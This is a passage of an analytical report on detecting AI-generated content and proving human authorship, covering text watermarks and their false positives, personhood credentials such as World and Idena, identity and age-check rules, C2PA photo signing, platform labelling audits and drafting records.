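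Neither team could test the detectors that the companies use. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations apply for access. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, schools and independent researchers. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no way to test a text for Claude's mark. If a university used such a detector to accuse a student, the student could not run it on their own essay.

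In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French company Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% for its new watermark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from the developer.

The watermark weakens quickly as text is edited, and a student can do the editing with a thesaurus. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The drop is steep because each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token also spoils the scores of the next four. Changing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 59% of the scores intact, and changing a quarter leaves about 24%.

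### Unmarked text that the detectors flag

Dao and colleagues show that a watermark's guarantee about false positives is weaker in practice because it holds only on average over all the keys a provider might draw, while the provider draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average false positive rate would be 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

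They drew 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks and ran each key on 10,000 unmarked passages from each of several sources. For the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, between 6% and 15% of keys, depending on the source, flagged more than 1.5% of passages when the target was 1%. This happens because people reuse phrases. A key that favors the words that commonly follow "the" raises the score of almost every English text. For their reconstruction of textGrain, which uses the four preceding tokens and so repeats the same context less often, no more than 4.5% of keys flagged more than 1.5% of passages on any source. Longer contexts therefore protect innocent writers, but they also make the watermark easier to remove by editing.

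Dao and colleagues found a worse problem with SynthID-Text's second, more sensitive detector. Its designers have no formula for how unmarked text should score, so they set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues used web pages as the sample, aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, and then tested the detector on other kinds of text.

| Unmarked text | Average share wrongly flagged |
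|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.4% |
| Other web pages | 1.1% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% |
| Legal documents | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

All 1,000 keys failed on the code. The results on the emails are perhaps more worrying, since these are ordinary prose that people wrote long before chatbots existed. SynthID-Text's simple detector, which averages the scores and uses a formula to set its threshold, flagged about 1% of each kind of text. The failure therefore comes from how the more sensitive detector sets its threshold, and a company could avoid it. Dao and colleagues suspect that companies use the more sensitive detector but could not confirm this, and they do not know what text companies use to set the threshold.

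For detectors that do have a formula, they recommend a much stricter threshold. If a detector wrongly flags at most one text in 40,000 on average over all keys, then no more than 0.5% of keys can flag over 0.5% of human texts, because a larger share of such keys would by itself push the average above that limit. On passages of 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold lowered the catch rate of SynthID-Text's simple detector from 98% to 93%, and the drop was larger on shorter passages. A university that wanted to use a watermark as evidence of misconduct should accept the lower catch rate, since a missed case does much less damage than a false accusation.

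### Claude's watermark and its critics

Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. A translation, however, carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. An author who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will therefore get a marked text, even though every idea in it is their own. The detector also recognises only Claude's key, so it cannot tell whether another company's model wrote a text. For some older Claude models, the mark may be missing if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

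Anthropic's watermarking announcement in August 2026 drew an angry response. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected that no writing tool should give up any clarity or quality to hide clues in the text. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complained that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to tidy or translate them. According to Nemecek and colleagues, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

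Their experiments give little support to the complaint that the watermark lowers quality. On prose, the watermark changed measured quality no more than running the model a second time did. On code, one model's programs passed their tests 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, and the other's showed no measurable loss. The experiments tested the general method on two small models, not on Claude. The results may also not persuade writers who care about a particular word, because a test of overall quality cannot detect that "grey" was better than "overcast" in one sentence.

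Some users also feared surveillance, and no outside experiment can settle whether the watermark identifies them. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. But a company that gave each customer a different key could find out who generated a text by checking which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for accredited auditors who can inspect how companies manage their keys. They also ask companies to publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, so that others can check the claims about quality.

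### AI music and human-verification puzzles

Detection can support a policy on AI-generated music even when most people cannot hear the difference. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97% failed to tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. Deezer's software can still identify much of it. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

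These numbers leave out any AI music that the software misses. The policy is still a sensible use of an imperfect detector, because losing some exposure harms a wrongly labelled musician much less than expulsion from university harms a student, and the musician can complain. Deezer can also look for fraud in suspicious listening patterns, which do not depend on how the music sounds.

Puzzles meant to admit people and keep out software are a less promising approach. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the test required correct answers across repeated attempts and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors.

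A website could exploit this weakness by showing several versions of the same visual puzzle and requiring a correct answer to each. At these success rates, most automated visitors would still get in, and those that failed could try again. Harder puzzles would also shut out more people, starting with those who have poor eyesight. A correct answer to an easy question is no longer good evidence that a person gave it, though the exam did not cover the other signals that websites use, such as mouse movements and the history of a connection.

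## Experience with proof of personhood and identity rules

Websites that can no longer rely on puzzles to tell people from bots can ask visitors for a credential from an issuer that has checked them, usually using biometrics or a state register. Companies and governments have already run such checks on millions of people. Adler and colleagues want personhood credentials to be limited to one per person and to hide the holder's identity. Few existing schemes do both, so their results only partly apply to such credentials.

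### World

World, formerly Worldcoin, comes close to that proposal. It was developed by Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes and face. Software turns the iris images into a code and checks that nobody has already enrolled with a matching one. The person then has a World ID on their phone, which can give each service a zero-knowledge proof and a separate nullifier.

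A person can have a World ID without having visited an Orb, World's iris scanner. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and an iris scan. Each service chooses which level to require. World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the Proof of Human credential still requires an Orb. A dating site that accepts selfies will have many more eligible users, but probably much weaker evidence that each of them has only one account.

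Many of the services that World announced in April were plans or trials. Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, and DocuSign was testing whether World ID could confirm that a digital signature came from a person. Okta and Vercel were working on ways to show that a human had approved an AI system's action.

*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes how the system works on Zoom. A participant's phone camera compares their face with the encrypted record from the Orb, and a blue badge then appears beside them. The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among the adopters, and financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. An employer wants to know whether the person on the screen is one of its employees or a deepfake. This has little to do with Sybil attacks, because the employer already knows how many employees it has.

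World had 1.7 million sign-ups in May 2023, shortly before its launch, and about 17.9 million in April 2026. In July 2026, Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World, reported that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people and that more than 39 million had joined the wider network. These figures come from the company and its investors. They suggest that Orb enrolment grew slowly during 2026. The total is less than 2% of the company's original goal of one billion, as InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) notes in a report on layoffs at Tools for Humanity.

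Use of the credential also looks modest. Eightco counts more than 475 million World ID proofs in three years, or about 26 for each person verified by an Orb. Some people enrolled only recently, and the total does not show how many proofs went to outside services.

Coverage is very uneven. Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that only about 1.1 million of World's users are in North America, which is well under 1% of the population. An American forum that required an Orb scan today would exclude nearly all of its potential members. World is responding by putting more Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, so that most residents there are within about ten minutes of one, but this won't help people in small towns.

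### Regulators and the iris code

Colombia has ordered World to leave. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the country's data-protection authority made its order final in June 2026, with no further appeal. World and Tools for Humanity must stop processing personal data there and delete all the sensitive data they have collected, including iris codes.

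The authority objected to unclear explanations and inadequate security, but its main objection was that World had paid people for their scans. It held that consent to biometric processing is not freely given if it depends on an economic incentive. This is a problem for any new credential. Few services accept a credential at first, so early users gain little from enrolling and the issuer is tempted to pay them.

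In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month and offer users services and subscriptions instead of tokens. Before scanning could resume, the AEPD warned in its *Advertencia* (2026) that the planned processing might breach the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Such a warning is preventive and does not establish that the company broke the law. The relaunch did not go ahead as planned, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

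Much of the dispute concerns whether an iris code is still personal data after World has protected it. The company splits the code among several organisations so that none of them can read it, and describes the result as anonymous. The Spanish regulator replied that a code used to check whether someone has enrolled before appears to fit the legal definition of biometric data. Colombia's authority similarly called encryption and fragmentation legitimate safeguards that do not make data anonymous if the system can still single a person out.

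Better cryptography may not settle this disagreement, because an issuer that wants to give each person only one credential has to recognise anyone who comes back for a second, and both regulators treat that ability as a reason to apply personal data rules. Deletion is also a problem, because if World erased a Colombian user's iris code but left their World ID valid, the user could enrol again in another country and hold two.

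The AEPD also said that an issuer should choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods and consider ones that do not use biometrics. A state that already keeps a reliable population register has a non-biometric alternative. A global issuer that wants to include people without documents can make a stronger case for scanning irises.

### Sold and rented accounts

Reports of a market in World accounts began soon after World launched. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) cited a Chinese outlet's report that buyers could get credentials for as little as $30. The company acknowledged the problem and announced measures against it. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a later screenshot, shared by an online investigator, in which sellers offered verified accounts from $0.50.

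Neither report measures how many accounts changed hands or how many still worked afterwards, and an advertised offer can be a scam. The price difference still matters a great deal, because with a cap of 100 messages per credential, a $30 account adds 30 cents to the cost of each message, while a 50-cent account adds half a cent.

A face check like the one on Zoom makes a sold account less useful, because the buyer's face will not match the Orb's record. The seller can still pass the check whenever the buyer asks, but the buyer then needs the seller's help for each check and cannot pay once for a password.

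Idena's history shows that such relationships can develop on a large scale. Idena is a blockchain network designed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward, without biometrics or documents. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines the network's records from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its failure.

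Idena used simultaneous testing, which Douceur had identified as a way to do without a central authority. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, and the participant had to pick the order that formed a story. A very quick person might manage two accounts, or in rare cases three. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, bots failed to create fake accounts during this period. Today's models might do better, as they do on other visual puzzles.

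The designers also tried to prevent people from selling accounts. Each account earned rewards in Idena's own tokens, and the software locked 20% of them as a stake. Anyone who still had the account's key could withdraw the stake, and doing so ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked having the seller invalidate the account right after the sale, and this risk grew with the stake.

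This discouraged outright sales, but operators could rent people instead. These operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers, recruited participants to solve the puzzles, kept copies of their keys and controlled their accounts between sessions. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards, and the three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. Some of the entities were cooperative, but Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that puppeteers controlled most of them.

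An account earned only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks, so a puppeteer who relied on these rewards could not pay the participant more than that. Frequent renewal did not help either, because the real person came back each time to pass the test for the puppeteer.

Idena paid people for having accounts, which gave puppeteers a source of income. World has also rewarded people for enrolling. A credential that pays nothing would be less attractive to puppeteers, unless spammers or political campaigns supplied the money. Limiting each person to one account still makes it more expensive to assemble large groups of fake members, but in a vote where each account counts equally, renting accounts on Idena's scale could decide the outcome.

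### The EU wallet and other state credentials

European governments could avoid enrolling people from scratch, because most of their residents already have state identity documents. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents such as an identity card or driving licence. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one.

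Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline for launching the wallet. The European Commission was still working out how to certify wallets, and Latvia had yet to finish its regulations and procurement. Residents will not have to use the wallet.

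The wallet contains a record called person identification data, which must be unique within the member state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using this record as a proof of personhood and explains why a website cannot simply ask for it. If a wallet shows the record in the ordinary way, websites can recognise the same person across visits. Single-use copies make this harder, but a state that shared its records with websites could still identify the visitor. Any website that asks a wallet for data must also register with the authorities, which is a lot to expect of a small forum.

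In Porcelli's design, only one organisation registers. It checks the person's wallet and gives them a limited number of tokens, each with a blind signature, which means the organisation signs the token without seeing its contents. The person's browser later redeems a token at a forum. The forum can verify the signature, but even the organisation that signed the token cannot tell who received it.

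The limit on tokens is not yet secure, because it holds only if the wallet restricts each person to one pseudonym with the issuer. Porcelli acknowledges that wallets will have to change before they can do this. Until then, someone could return under another pseudonym and collect a second supply of tokens. The design also lets holders delegate tokens to software.

The EU's separate age-verification system is closer to everyday use. A provider checks a person's age once and gives their app a batch of attestations showing only that the person is above a certain age. According to Porcelli, websites do not have to register to verify these attestations, and the Commission has urged member states to make the system available by the end of 2026. Because one adult may use a fresh attestation for every account, and a website cannot tell that the accounts belong to the same person, an age attestation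 is not a personhood credential.

Germany has had something closer to a personhood credential since 2010. The chip in its identity card can confirm that the holder is over a given age without revealing a birth date, and can generate a different pseudonym for each service. A service could use the pseudonym to stop one person from opening two accounts. But a replacement card generates a new pseudonym, so a banned user can come back after renewing their card.

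All these systems would leave out people who do not have the right state's documents. If a forum accepted only EU wallets, a Brazilian reader could not join. Such requirements could divide international discussions by country, depending on which governments have issued a suitable credential.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Sites usually checked the person's name against their resident registration number, which the state assigns to every citizen. The rule first covered sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. Users could still hide their identity from other readers behind a nickname, but the authorities could ask the site for it.

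The government wanted the rule to reduce abuse, but the measured effect was small. Ji-Suk Woo of Seoul National University compared posts from before and after the rule and found that the share of slanderous posts fell from 13.9% to 12.2%, while the average number of participants, counted by IP address, fell from 2,585 to 737. Daegon Cho's *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011) is more favourable to the rule. Cho found that participation dropped at first but later recovered, and that abusive language became less common overall.

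Both studies compare one period with another, but South Korean politics and online habits also changed over those years. Both report a small fall in abuse, but they differ on how long people stayed away. That is harder to judge because the number of comments can recover even if some people, such as those with reason to fear their employer or the police, never return.

South Korean websites had to keep proof of each poster's identity while the post was online and for six months afterwards. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. The stolen records included names, telephone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Korean sites had collected such numbers before the rule took effect, so the rule was not the only cause. Leaks like this also weaken identity checks, since a correct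 name and number are poor evidence of identity once criminals have copies.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined, and it gave weight to the burden on anonymous speech and the risk of leaks. It also noted that users had moved to foreign websites, which the rule did not reach in practice. In 2009, Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube to avoid verifying users, who could get around this by choosing another country in their settings.

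A personhood credential would not give the website a name, so it should scare fewer people into silence and leave less for hackers to steal from each site. But the Korean results are weak evidence about whether it would reduce abuse, because any deterrent effect in South Korea came from commenters knowing that the authorities could trace them. A personhood credential would deter abuse only through the threat of a ban that is hard to evade. The move to foreign sites is a better guide to what would happen with credentials, because people can avoid any check that only some websites require.

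### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required websites that show pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. Websites can choose among several methods, including a facial scan that estimates age, a photograph of an identity document and a credit card check. Users may not have to give their name, but many of the methods reveal it to the company doing the check.

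Many people avoided the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country. Daily use of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 650,000 people before the rules took effect to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, according to *Online Nation 2025*, a report by the communications regulator Ofcom. These counts do not separate children from adults who did not want to show a document, and VPNs have other uses. Some users also fooled the facial scans. Soon after the rules began, players of the video game *Death Stranding* passed Discord's check by pointing their phones at a realistic character on a screen.

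A VPN works here because the rule applies only to visitors from one country. It would not help someone get a second account on a forum that requires a credential from every visitor, whatever their country. The game-character trick is more relevant, because any issuer that enrols people through a phone camera faces the same kind of attack, and AI can now generate a suitable face on demand. In-person enrolment, as at an Orb or a passport office, is much harder to fool this way.

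In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had reached the systems of a company that handled its customer support, and may have obtained images of government documents belonging to about 70,000 users worldwide. Most of those users had sent the images to appeal against a decision about their age. Even if the automatic age check deleted its data as promised, people whose age it got wrong had to send a passport or licence to a support desk.

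An issuer of personhood credentials would need a similar desk for people who have lost their phones or whom the system has mistaken for someone else. With one issuer, users would have to show their documents only once, rather than to every website, but a single breach could affect everyone. Porcelli cites evidence that such concentration has already happened in American states that require age checks, where one provider serves over 60% of the websites that verify visitors. That provider often collects face photographs, identity documents and the name of the website the person wants to visit.

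### Biometric checks in Indian food aid

Wrongful exclusion is difficult to measure online because people who give up trying to get in seldom contact the website. The best evidence comes from a subsidised grain programme in the Indian state of Jharkhand, which Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). The programme served 15 million people, and the state introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops in a random order across 132 sub-districts. Because the order was random, later differences between early and late areas were probably due to the checks.

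To collect grain, a member of the household had to match a fingerprint to their record in Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. For the average household, the requirement slightly increased the cost of collecting grain and did not significantly change how much it received. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10% less, a loss that an official who looked only at the average would have missed.

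The checks by themselves did not reduce theft either. They could show that the right customer had come to the shop, but a dishonest shopkeeper could take a genuine fingerprint and hand over less grain than the customer was due. Personhood credentials have the same limitation when misconduct does not depend on false identities, as when a real person with a single account harasses other members.

The government later used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and cut new deliveries by that amount. Theft then fell a great deal, but so did the amount genuine recipients received. If a shopkeeper had already sold the missing grain, customers bore part of the shortage.

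The 10% figure does not predict what would happen on websites. Losing access to a forum is far less serious than losing food, so people will make more effort to keep a ration than an account. Online users also lack the help of a shopkeeper who knows them. In both settings, refusals need to be counted separately for people with worn fingerprints, old phones or incomplete documents before a credential becomes compulsory.

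### What users understand and accept

The privacy of a personhood credential depends on mathematics that few users will check. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025) explored how people reason about such promises of privacy through interviews with 23 participants in the United States, the EU and the UK. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes, and participants also sketched how they would want a credential to work.

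Their suggestions included credentials that expire, repeated biometric checks and government supervision of the issuers. Expiry dates and repeated checks would mean more frequent scans, and government supervision conflicts with the worry that a government could use its power over issuers to silence critics. People who trust their government may see no conflict, and the study included no one from a country like Colombia, where World had recruited users.

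The sample was also unusually well prepared for the subject. Nearly two-thirds of participants had a background in technology, and the same proportion had a graduate degree. If they found the guarantees hard to judge, most users will find it even harder. The study can reveal misunderstandings, but it is too small to estimate how many people would enrol.

Surveys about the British age checks suggest that support for a rule is a poor guide to willingness to comply with it. When Ipsos polled Britons shortly after the checks began, a clear majority supported them, but far fewer said they were willing to prove their age to use a dating app or a pornographic website. Part of this reluctance may be specific to embarrassing websites. A credential for commenting on local news might meet less resistance, although it would offer people less in return.

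Enrolment figures do not show why people enrol or stay away, but InternetUA suggests that World may have spread slowly because people are unwilling to hand over biometric data and have to visit an Orb in person. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, compares the public's reaction to the early distrust of fingerprint sensors on phones, which faded as people used them. The comparison is imperfect because a phone's sensor only has to recognise its owner, while an Orb has to check a newcomer against everyone who has enrolled.

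Payment makes enrolment figures even harder to interpret. Someone who accepts tokens for a scan may understand the credential and approve of it, or may just need the money. Colombia's regulator concluded that World had not clearly explained what it would do with the data. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe Idena's puppeteers as better-informed people who profited from less-informed ones. An issuer could learn more by explaining the credential to two random groups, paying only one, and asking both a few months later what they thought they had agreed to.

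## Audits of signed photos, video and writing

Personhood credentials concern the person behind an account, so an institution needs other evidence to establish how someone made a particular photograph, video or essay. Cameras and AI products now attach signed records to many pictures, and journalists have tested what happens to AI products' records on social media. Writing has no equivalent of a camera sensor, so authors rely on drafting histories and promises.

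### What a C2PA record contains

A C2PA record is built from statements called assertions. One might give the camera model, another the time, and another an edit such as a crop. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera or editing program combines the assertions and the hash that ties them to the picture into a claim, then signs it.

Software that checks the record must also determine whether to trust whoever certified the signer's key. C2PA maintains a Trust List of approved certificate authorities that all checking software must recognise, and an organisation can add others for its own use. Trusted timestamps show when each signature was made. If someone steals a key, the issuer can withdraw trust from signatures made after the theft and leave earlier ones valid.

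The record is usually stored inside the file, where ordinary software can delete it. According to TechInformed, C2PA addresses this by adding an invisible watermark or calculating a fingerprint of the picture, either of which can help software find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. This can reconnect a screenshot with its record. But the match is only approximate, so unlike a hash, it cannot show that the picture is unaltered.

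A valid record can also leave out an important step. If someone edits an AI-generated image in ordinary software, the resulting file can have both a valid record suggesting human authorship and a watermark showing that AI made it. Each check succeeds separately, so a platform would notice the conflict only if it ran both.

### One photograph's journey

In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a service that issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks records (Canon, 2026). The service supports two camera models. If a news photographer covering a flood with a Canon EOS R1 has loaded a certificate and switched signing on, the camera signs each picture.

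At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. A program that supports C2PA adds a signed description of these changes. A program that doesn't support it may drop the record, or keep it with a hash that no longer matches the picture. The newspaper's website then makes smaller copies for phones, and each copy needs a new signature.

The record can also be lost when a reader saves the picture and posts it on a social network. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested AI-generated videos and found that cropping one, or just saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, removed the data that many platforms use for labels. The platform then compresses the upload and may discard whatever is left of the record.

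Even if the camera, the editing program, the website, the reader's device and the platform each preserve the record 90% of the time, it survives all five steps only 59% of the time.

### Cameras, phones and AI products in late 2026

Camera makers first offered signing mainly to news organisations and are now extending it. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence for Sony's service. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still pictures but not video, and uses depth measurements to check that the camera photographed a real scene and not a screen. The Phoblographer contrasts Leica's built-in signing chip with Sony's licence and Nikon's requirement that users request a certificate.

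Google supports C2PA in its Pixel camera and photo-editing tools. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, includes an AI-generated image that a public checking site accepted as an unedited Pixel photograph.

The iPhone 18 Pro signs photos with Apple's own system, a choice that InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes as a move away from C2PA. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how the system works. Sam Gregory directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, has worked on the C2PA standard and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. In a special mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before any processing, and the phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom and exposure. If the photographer later wants to share the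 photo, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make it viewable, and sign it. Readers can then compare an edited version with what the sensor recorded.

AI companies attach records to show that a picture is artificial. Google and OpenAI use C2PA, and Anthropic adds C2PA records to supported image files that Claude produces. TikTok is previewing a public tool that checks for both C2PA data and invisible watermarks. TikTok cautions that the tool may miss content whose metadata is gone or whose watermark has degraded, according to EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking and open-source investigation network.

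### What platforms did with marked files

In 2025 *The Washington Post* tested eight large social platforms with an AI-generated video that carried a record of its origin. According to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, all eight removed the record. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

Indicator has run two larger audits of labels on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. For the audit published in October 2025, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own products.

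In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table shows the results and the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated, assuming that 10% of posts in the feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels human work by mistake.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Share of unlabelled posts that would be AI-generated |
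|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 3.5% |
| YouTube | about 50% | about 5% |
| TikTok | about 33% | about 7% |
| Instagram (15 of 105 images) | 14% | 8.7% |

On Instagram, a viewer would learn almost nothing from a missing label, because the chance that a post is AI-generated falls only from 10% to 8.7%.

Companies could fix some of the causes without any scientific advance. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta AI records how an image was made in a field of the file's ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't reading that field. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but use it internally without showing it to users.

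Labelling in real feeds is probably worse than the table suggests. Every file in Indicator's second audit came from a large company that had promised to help people recognise AI content, and nobody was trying to deceive the platforms. Someone spreading a fake video can use a model that doesn't mark its output, or remove the mark before posting. The audits used AI-generated files, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens to signed photographs from cameras.

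### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who needed to show their work was trustworthy. Eight days after the release, the company confirmed a serious flaw.

The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode let it sign a picture that another camera had taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

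Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. This was the right response to the forgeries, but honest photographers lost their proof too. Nikon told customers they could no longer use their pictures' credentials as evidence of origin. Timestamps couldn't restore proof for the genuine pictures, because the camera had been vulnerable since the service began and no signature predated the flaw.

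Even so, revocation did not stop the forgeries from passing as genuine. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so anyone who avoided connecting could keep signing. The usual checking tools checked for revocation only if the user turned on a setting, though Horshack's forgeries failed when it was on. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Horshack also showed that other checking sites still accepted the false images. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to check for revocation by default.

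C2PA does not require a fresh check of the certificate each time because an archive may want to verify a photograph decades from now, when the certificate has expired and the manufacturer no longer answers queries. Instead, the signer can attach evidence that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and software can go on accepting the record after the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. This works well for expired certificates and for keys stolen on a known date, but poorly for a camera that was faulty from the start, because its certificate was valid when it signed a forgery.

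### Anonymous photographers and older phones

A record can identify the photographer, depending on the settings. Nikon's manual lists the photographer among the details its camera can record. C2PA does not require a name, but the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines an optional way for a named person to sign part of a record. A staff photographer may want credit, while someone filming police violence may need to keep their name out of the file.

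Removing the photographer's name from a signed picture does not always hide their identity. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone who can link one picture to the camera's owner can link the rest. An exact time may also identify the photographer if only a few people were present.

Apple puts the same signature on every finished Reference Image, so readers cannot use the signature to tell one photographer's phone from another's. Gregory considers this separation of trust from identity one of the system's main strengths. Apple's scheme also needs no location data, which some earlier tools collected as supporting evidence. Developers quoted by InfoQ object that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The original signed file is also specific to the phone and remains recoverable there for 30 days after processing, so police who seize the phone in that time might be able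 to recover it.

Many people have no suitable device. Sony charges for a licence, Canon's service covers only two professional models, and Apple's requires its latest Pro phone. The people whose footage most needs defending often have none of these. Gregory recalls that he and his colleagues began building their own tools for trustworthy photos and video about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. If signed pictures became normal, a government could cite a missing signature as another reason to dismiss a witness. Newsrooms can guard against this by continuing to check unsigned pictures against landmarks, weather and other people's footage.

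### Drafting records

A writer can sign a text file, but the signature does not show who composed the words. Software that records the drafting process is the closest equivalent to a signing camera. For example, Google Docs keeps a version history, and Grammarly's Authorship feature distinguishes typed text from pasted and AI-generated text.

Revision histories are better at exposing careless cheating than at proving honest work. In *Harris v. Adams*, the revision history supported the school's case because it showed that the student had spent so little time in the document. A longer history would not have proved that he wrote the work himself, because anyone can retype AI text. At 40 words a minute, typing 1,500 words takes less than 40 minutes.

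An institution can make cheating harder by watching writers more closely. A screen recording would show a chatbot in another window, and a camera in the room might show a second computer. But such monitoring also exposes abandoned passages, working hours and whatever else is on the desk. A journalist's early drafts may name confidential sources, so handing over a full history to prove authorship could break a promise of confidentiality.

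Drafting records also make some honest work look copied, such as when a person writes by hand and types up the final version, or dictates long passages because typing is painful. A school that treats an odd record as misconduct will make false accusations, as happens with detectors. Asking the student to explain the essay in person requires less surveillance.

### Human-made marks

Other schemes rely on authors' declarations. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its trademarked Human Authored logo in 2025. To use it, authors declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and sign a licence agreement. An author who lies breaks that agreement, which gives the Guild grounds for legal action.

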